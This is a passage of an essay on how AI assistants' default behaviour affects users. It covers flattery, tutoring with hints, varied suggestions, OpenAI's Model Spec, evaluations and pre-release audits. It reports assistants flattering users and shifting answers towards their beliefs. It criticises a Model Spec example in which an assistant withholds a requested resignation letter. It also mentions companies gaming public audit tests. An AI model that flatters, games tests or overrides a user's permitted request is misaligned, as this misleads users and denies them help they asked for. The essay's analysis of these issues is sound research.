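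Myra Cheng, who led the quarrel experiments, told the Associated Press (2026) that companies might have to retrain their models to change which answers they favour. She also suggested the simpler remedy of instructing chatbots to challenge users more. Both approaches can change the assistant's behaviour. Anthropic's retraining halved flattery in conversations about relationships. But no trial has given the retrained assistant to some users and the old one to others to test whether the two groups handle their quarrels differently.

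Companies could also remove the praise from an assistant's replies but leave the bias in its answers. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* explains a distinction that a research group at MIT makes between "verbal" sycophancy, which is praise and reassurance, and "numerical" sycophancy, which is moving the answer itself towards what the user believes. An assistant that stopped calling users' questions brilliant would look more honest, but it could still shift its estimate of a business plan's chances towards the user's own.

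The MIT researchers think some verbal flattery may be useful, for example to encourage a new employee who lacks confidence. They are testing different amounts of both kinds to see how they change people's decisions. This seems worthwhile, because few people would want an assistant that always agrees or always objects.

The earlier experiments showed that users often prefer the flattering version. A company can avoid flattery entirely by making its assistant decline personal questions. Cheng told the Mountain View Voice (2026) that this is technically possible but wouldn't make for an engaging product. Such an assistant also couldn't help users with personal tasks like writing to Sam.

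### More varied suggestions

There is much less evidence on how to restore variety. One approach changes how the model picks its words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common.

Suppose an assistant has three possible openings for an apology. It uses the first 88% of the time, the second 11%, and the third, which is clumsy, 1%. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these shares to about 68%, 24% and 7%. The chance that two users get the same opening falls from 79% to 53%, but the clumsy opening becomes seven times as common, because a higher temperature favours less likely wording regardless of its quality.

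Another approach is to show several different suggestions. If everyone accepts the only opening on offer, all the emails start the same way. If there are five openings, and 60% of people take the first and 10% take each of the others, the chance that two emails start the same way falls to 40%. The gain depends on people reading past the first suggestion, which takes time, and on the five being really different. The repetitive metaphors reported in *Artificial Hivemind* are a reason to doubt that they would be.

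The timing of suggestions may also matter. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, GPT-4o adapted only after the writer had typed something recognisably Indian. An assistant that waited for the user's first sentence before suggesting anything would have had more text to adapt to. This change would be simple to test.

### What a different default costs

The most certain drawback of the NUMI tutor is that it took longer over each question. This is acceptable in a fixed 50-minute lesson, but at home, students finish sooner with an assistant that answers at once.

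Students can also leave an assistant that gives hints for a rival that gives answers. Suppose answers lower exam marks by 17%, as in Turkey, and hints don't lower them at all. If 40% of the students switch, the average loss across all of them is 0.4 × 17%, or about 7%. The true figure would probably be higher, because the students who rely most on answers are the likeliest to leave. The Chinese pupils' use of general assistants instead of AI tutors is some evidence for this worry.

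A company that acts alone therefore risks losing users without protecting them. Its rivals have an incentive not to follow, particularly if people judge an assistant by how pleasant or quick it is.

Hints are also a nuisance to people who don't need to learn. A programmer who has written the same function a hundred times gains nothing from being asked how they would begin. LaMontagne gives the example of an experienced manager who wants facts without padding. Such users would benefit from less flattery but not from more questions, and the defaults discussed here can be changed separately.

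The tutors at Harvard and in Taipei asked students to make an attempt before seeing an answer, which offers a partial compromise. For the apology, the assistant could ask for one sentence about what the user regrets and then help with the rest. This would only briefly delay someone who knows what they want to say. It would still annoy someone who only wants the email sent, and they could type anything to get past it.

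### Warning users instead

A warning avoids most of these drawbacks. The assistant stays as fast and agreeable as before, and users who don't care can ignore the warning.

The evidence that warnings work is weak, however. Telling people that autocomplete was biased didn't reduce its effect on their opinions, and telling them that an AI had written a flattering reply made it no less persuasive. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more hopeful, since people seemed to discount flattery they expected, but a warning can't give users the arguments an assistant has left out.

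A warning may also fail to protect skills, because a student who believes that copying answers harms learning may still copy when the homework is due tomorrow. GPT Tutor prevented the loss of learning without students having to resist that temptation. Khanmigo also withheld answers, but its benefit depended on students choosing to ask for help, and most of them usually didn't. Changing a default is more likely to work than a warning when the change takes effect without the user having to act.

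## Who should set the defaults, and by what standard

A default takes effect without any action by the user, which gives power to whoever sets it. For a general assistant, that is mainly the company that trains the model, although a school or business that builds its own product on the model can change much of its default behaviour. The case for holding companies responsible for the defaults they set has five steps.

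1. An assistant has to behave in some way when the user hasn't said how.
2. Most users keep that behaviour.
3. It affects them in ways they did not choose.
4. The company can foresee and measure these effects.
5. The company therefore owes its users some care in setting the default.

The first four steps are factual. The fifth also depends on the moral premise that people who can foresee such effects on others should be careful about those effects.

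### Objections to the argument

A company can't avoid choosing a default by making the assistant ask about everything, because constant questioning is also a default, and it would irritate users. A better objection is that no default is neutral, so a company that picks one for its users' good imposes its own idea of what is good. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about instructions. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

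That is a good reason to follow a user's instructions, but it doesn't help when there are none. If someone asks for an apology to Sam without mentioning length or candour, the assistant still has to choose how long and how candid to make it. OpenAI (2025) makes judgements of this kind in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. It wants the assistant to assume that a user's long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". Those goals aren't neutral, though most people would probably accept them.

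The second step looks weaker if users can easily customize the assistant. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) points out that people can tell ChatGPT which traits to have, how to talk and what rules to follow, and concludes that "there's no single experience with ChatGPT". But users can change only the defaults they notice, and the usage records suggest that only a minority customize their assistant, though that minority was as large as 30% in Anthropic's sample of conversations.

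Adults also have a right to hand over dull work. A manager who has an assistant write every routine letter may know that her own letters will get worse, and not mind. There seems to be little reason for a company to protect a skill that its owner doesn't want to keep. This objection is right, and it limits the argument to effects that people don't foresee, and so don't agree to when they choose to use an assistant. The experiments described earlier found several of these. People called a flattering AI "objective", students overestimated how much they had learned, and writers didn't notice that autocomplete had changed their opinions.

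The effects of a default can be hard to foresee. OpenAI failed to catch the flattery in its own April 2025 update, and a loss of skill may take months to appear, and may only show outside the chat. But a company can run experiments that outsiders can't. OpenAI explains in its release notes that it adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models based on "ongoing experiments" that weigh the quality of answers against their speed. So it already tests defaults on its users and could measure other outcomes as well. Where an effect is still uncertain, the company's duty is mainly to investigate it.

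The last objection is that care can turn into paternalism, overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. A default is milder than a ban because the user can change it, but it can still be presumptuous. In one example from the Model Spec, a user who earlier told the assistant they are saving for a home now says they are sick of their job, plan to quit the next day and want help with a resignation letter. OpenAI approves of the assistant holding back the letter, warning that quitting could delay the down payment and suggesting other things to consider first. It classes simply supplying the letter as a violation.

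Some users would be grateful for that warning, and others would feel lectured when they had only asked for a letter. Writing the letter and adding a sentence about the savings would have suited both groups. It would also have been closer to OpenAI's guideline, which is to raise such a concern briefly and then respect the user's decision.

Companies have a duty to users to take care over effects that users don't notice but would object to if they did. They owe children more care, because children have a weaker claim to make their own mistakes with their education.

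### Four standards

Choosing defaults carefully requires some idea of what they should achieve. The simplest standard is what users prefer now. Companies can measure this easily, through ratings and return visits, and don't have to second-guess adults' choices. But people often like flattery in the moment, and Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement.

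A second standard is what users would endorse on reflection, if they knew how the default affected them. This deals with flattery better than the first standard does, but people's values change, so it matters when they reflect. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should give weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves.

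Suppose that on the night homework is due, a student rates being given the answer 9 out of 10 and being given a hint 4. By the exam, the same student would rate the answer 2 and the hint 8. If the first ratings have weight w and the later ones have weight 1 − w, the answer scores 9w + 2(1 − w) and the hint scores 4w + 8(1 − w). The answer scores higher only if w is above 6/11, or about 55%. The calculation makes the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to choose w.

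A third standard is whether users can still do tasks without the assistant. Researchers can test this directly, which is a large advantage over guessing what users would want on reflection. But the standard doesn't settle which skills are worth keeping, and applying it to every skill would require people to keep up even long division.

The fourth standard, keeping a population varied, is different because no single conversation can meet or fail it. A user gains almost nothing from being unlike strangers, so few would ask for variety. Not all variety is worth protecting. Tomašev and colleagues model some values as useful across a whole society and others as suited to one community's circumstances. On that view, a shared default does the most harm when it replaces a value that suited its community.

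### Four cases

The table gives the default that each standard seems to favour in four ordinary cases. These are judgements, not findings.

| Case | Preferred now | Endorsed on reflection | Keeps the skill | Keeps variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with homework due | The answer | Enough help to learn the method | Hints | Hardly matters for sums, but does for essays |
| Professional who wants a routine letter | A finished letter | A finished letter | Comments on a draft | A choice of drafts |
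| Second-language writer | Fluent text | Fluent text that keeps the meaning | Corrections with reasons | Corrections that leave the phrasing alone |
| Someone upset after a quarrel | Sympathy and agreement | Sympathy, then the other side | Questions about what happened | Advice fitted to the quarrel |

The student's case has the sharpest conflict, and the Model Spec partly leaves it to developers, the businesses or schools that build products on OpenAI's models. In one example, a developer has set up an algebra tutor to give only hints, and a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve a problem. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant keeps to hints because a developer's instructions outrank a user's.

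A school can therefore set a default that its pupils can't switch off inside that product, though they can still open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab. The school is better placed than OpenAI to set this default because it knows what the homework is for and can check the result in a supervised exam. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. A tutor that withholds answers would lose users in the same way.

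Most objections to outsourcing don't apply to a routine letter about a late invoice. The professional has probably written hundreds of them, and the recipient wants the invoice number. A personal letter is different, and OpenAI's examples reflect this. When a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the approved reply is to ask about tone and shared memories first, and a complete but generic card counts as a violation. The apology to Sam seems closer to the card than to the invoice letter, so asking what the user regrets would be a reasonable default.

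Second-language writers have the strongest claim to fluent text, because readers may judge their ideas by their grammar. Asking them to keep awkward phrasing for the sake of variety would add to a disadvantage they already have. An assistant would protect them better by changing only what they asked it to change, which OpenAI's Model Spec already requires. Yet when Abdulhai and colleagues told three models to correct only the grammar of student essays, all three, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, changed much more. Getting models to follow the existing rule would help these writers more than adding a new one.

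Companies are most likely to confuse kindness with agreement when their assistants comfort a user after a quarrel. The Model Spec rules out even white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. Instead of saying that she surely will, the assistant should express sympathy, explain that it can't predict her response and offer to talk about rebuilding trust. But many users who have quarrelled don't ask such a question. They only describe their side, and the assistant can flatter them without lying by leaving out the other side. A good default would be to offer sympathy first and then ask how the quarrel might have looked to the other person.

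Reflective endorsement gives the most sensible results in these cases, but it is also the standard under which a company can most easily substitute its own guesses for what users would endorse. Tests of unaided skill can check those guesses, especially for students. It is better to monitor variety across many users than to give any one of them a worse letter for the sake of variety.

### What OpenAI has committed to

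Companies have begun to write down how their assistants should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and Microsoft has drafted a code for its models. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI, any employee can propose changes and the public can comment, but a group from across the company makes the final decision.

The document gives each rule a level of authority, which determines how easily someone can set it aside. The October 2025 version gives these levels to the rules most relevant to users' habits.

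| Rule | Level | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | Root | Nothing in a conversation |
| Don't flatter | User | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
| Don't change text beyond what the user asked | User | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
| Ask when the request is unclear | Guideline | An instruction, or the context alone |
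| Point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | An instruction, or the context alone |

OpenAI has a fixed rule for emotional reliance, but whether the assistant mentions learning or other long-term goals depends on context. The rule against flattery falls between these, because only an explicit request can lift it. The assistant therefore shouldn't agree more with a user who merely sounds hurt. A developer can also make the request, without the user seeing it.

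On flattery, OpenAI wants the assistant to behave like "a firm sounding board" and to give the same facts however the user phrases a question. It also commits to training the assistant for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company therefore decides which time is beneficial, though a user who enjoys flattery might consider all of it beneficial.

The length and tone of the assistant's replies depend more on frequent product changes. In March 2026, OpenAI cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to send another message. In May, it updated its GPT-5.5 Instant model to give fewer overlong answers. The Model Spec has also changed since October 2025. A December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, mainly about safety. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could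 make the models less deferential if they follow it.

OpenAI does measure whether they follow the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a test of 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of it:

1. A model replies to each conversation.
2. GPT-5 Thinking, acting as a grader, scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times.
3. The middle score counts, and only a 6 or 7 is a pass.

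GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.3 Instant 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, scored highest at 89%. A model that shares the grader's tendencies may have an advantage, so a different grader should check this result. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test weights every prompt equally, regardless of how important it is or how often it comes up in real use.

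The test is too coarse for users to learn much from it about any one default. It averages fewer than three conversations per part of the document, and its scenarios are simple. It can't show whether an assistant gives in on the tenth message of an argument. OpenAI has other tests for flattery, but the overall pass rate can't replace their results.

Search Engine Journal explains that OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Based on internal tests and reviews by clinicians, it reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standard, but that range isn't specific to emotional reliance. The figures also measure only the assistant's replies, not whether users became less reliant.

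### Audits before release

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues called flattery a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm". They doubt that competition will reduce it, because users trust and return to the models that flatter them. They suggest that regulators could require an audit before a model is released, to measure how often it flatters users and how likely it is to reinforce users' harmful views of themselves. They also want developers to train models for long-term social outcomes as well as short-term satisfaction.

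The first part of such an audit is feasible now, since researchers have run similar tests on dozens of models. Setting the pass mark is harder, because under a rule such as "no more flattering than a human", an auditor would still have to choose which humans to compare with. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit comparison may reflect the norms of a particular population. The two-sided quarrel test described earlier avoids this problem, because an auditor doesn't have to decide who was in the right.

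Companies would also learn to pass the tests. If the questions were public, a company could train its model on them without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Auditors would need new tests each time, including long conversations in which the user pushes back.

OpenAI's release notes list five changes to the tone or style of its Instant models between 22 January and 28 May 2026, most of them updates to a model already in use. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o so flattering was also a change to an existing model. Auditing only new models would miss such changes, but fully auditing every update could delay improvements for weeks. A workable compromise would be a short automatic test for every update and a full audit for each new model.

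None of this would show what happens to users. Cheng and colleagues also want auditors to measure the potential to reinforce harmful self-views, which requires experiments with people. Those are slower and more expensive, and existing experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a neutral assistant would help. It is therefore too early for a legal limit on flattery, though not for a duty to test and publish the results.

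### Practices and what they cost

Companies could easily have their assistants ask users what they want help for, without waiting for a regulator. A student who answers "to learn this for Friday's test" has given the assistant a good reason to hold back the solution. The question adds a step, and it loses its effect if asked too often. In its guidance on assistants that carry out tasks, OpenAI warns that asking for too many confirmations could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Asking once per course or project would be better than asking every time. Some students would lie, but those who want to learn would get the right help without having to find a study mode.

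Defaults could also vary by task without the assistant asking the user, with hints for homework and finished text for invoices. The assistant would have to recognise homework, and even a good classifier would make many mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are homework, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 45 homework requests and 95 others, so about two-thirds of the requests that got hints would not be homework. School accounts and stated ages would be better triggers than wording alone. A visible button for the full answer would make unwanted hints less annoying for adults.

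Settings should be visible and should last. A user who has asked for blunt criticism shouldn't have to repeat the request after the next update. The drawback is that a lasting record can become out of date. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant's record of a user's values, M, moves towards the user's current values, V, by a fraction λ at each step:

M(next) = (1 − λ)M + λV.

If λ is 0.1 and the user's values change suddenly and then stay put, the record takes seven steps to move just over halfway to the new values. Occasionally showing users their settings, with a chance to change them, would limit this problem but add another interruption.

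The most valuable practice would be to measure what users can do without the assistant. A company could recruit volunteers, randomly give them different defaults for several months and then test their writing or maths unaided. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 SD, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1²,

or nearly 1,600 people in each group. For a company with a billion users, that is very few. The harder costs are keeping volunteers until the final test, protecting their data and publishing a result that might embarrass the company. Outside researchers should run the tests, or at least have access to the data, because a company has an obvious interest in finding no effect.

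Finally, companies should announce changes to defaults in terms that people can check. OpenAI already publishes many of its changes, but users can't tell from a phrase like "more measured and grounded in tone" whether the assistant will disagree with them more often. Average answer length and the rate of flattery before and after the change would be more useful. Publishing these figures would take little effort, though it would draw complaints from users who would otherwise not have noticed the change. Exact dates would also let researchers check whether users' own work changed at the same time.
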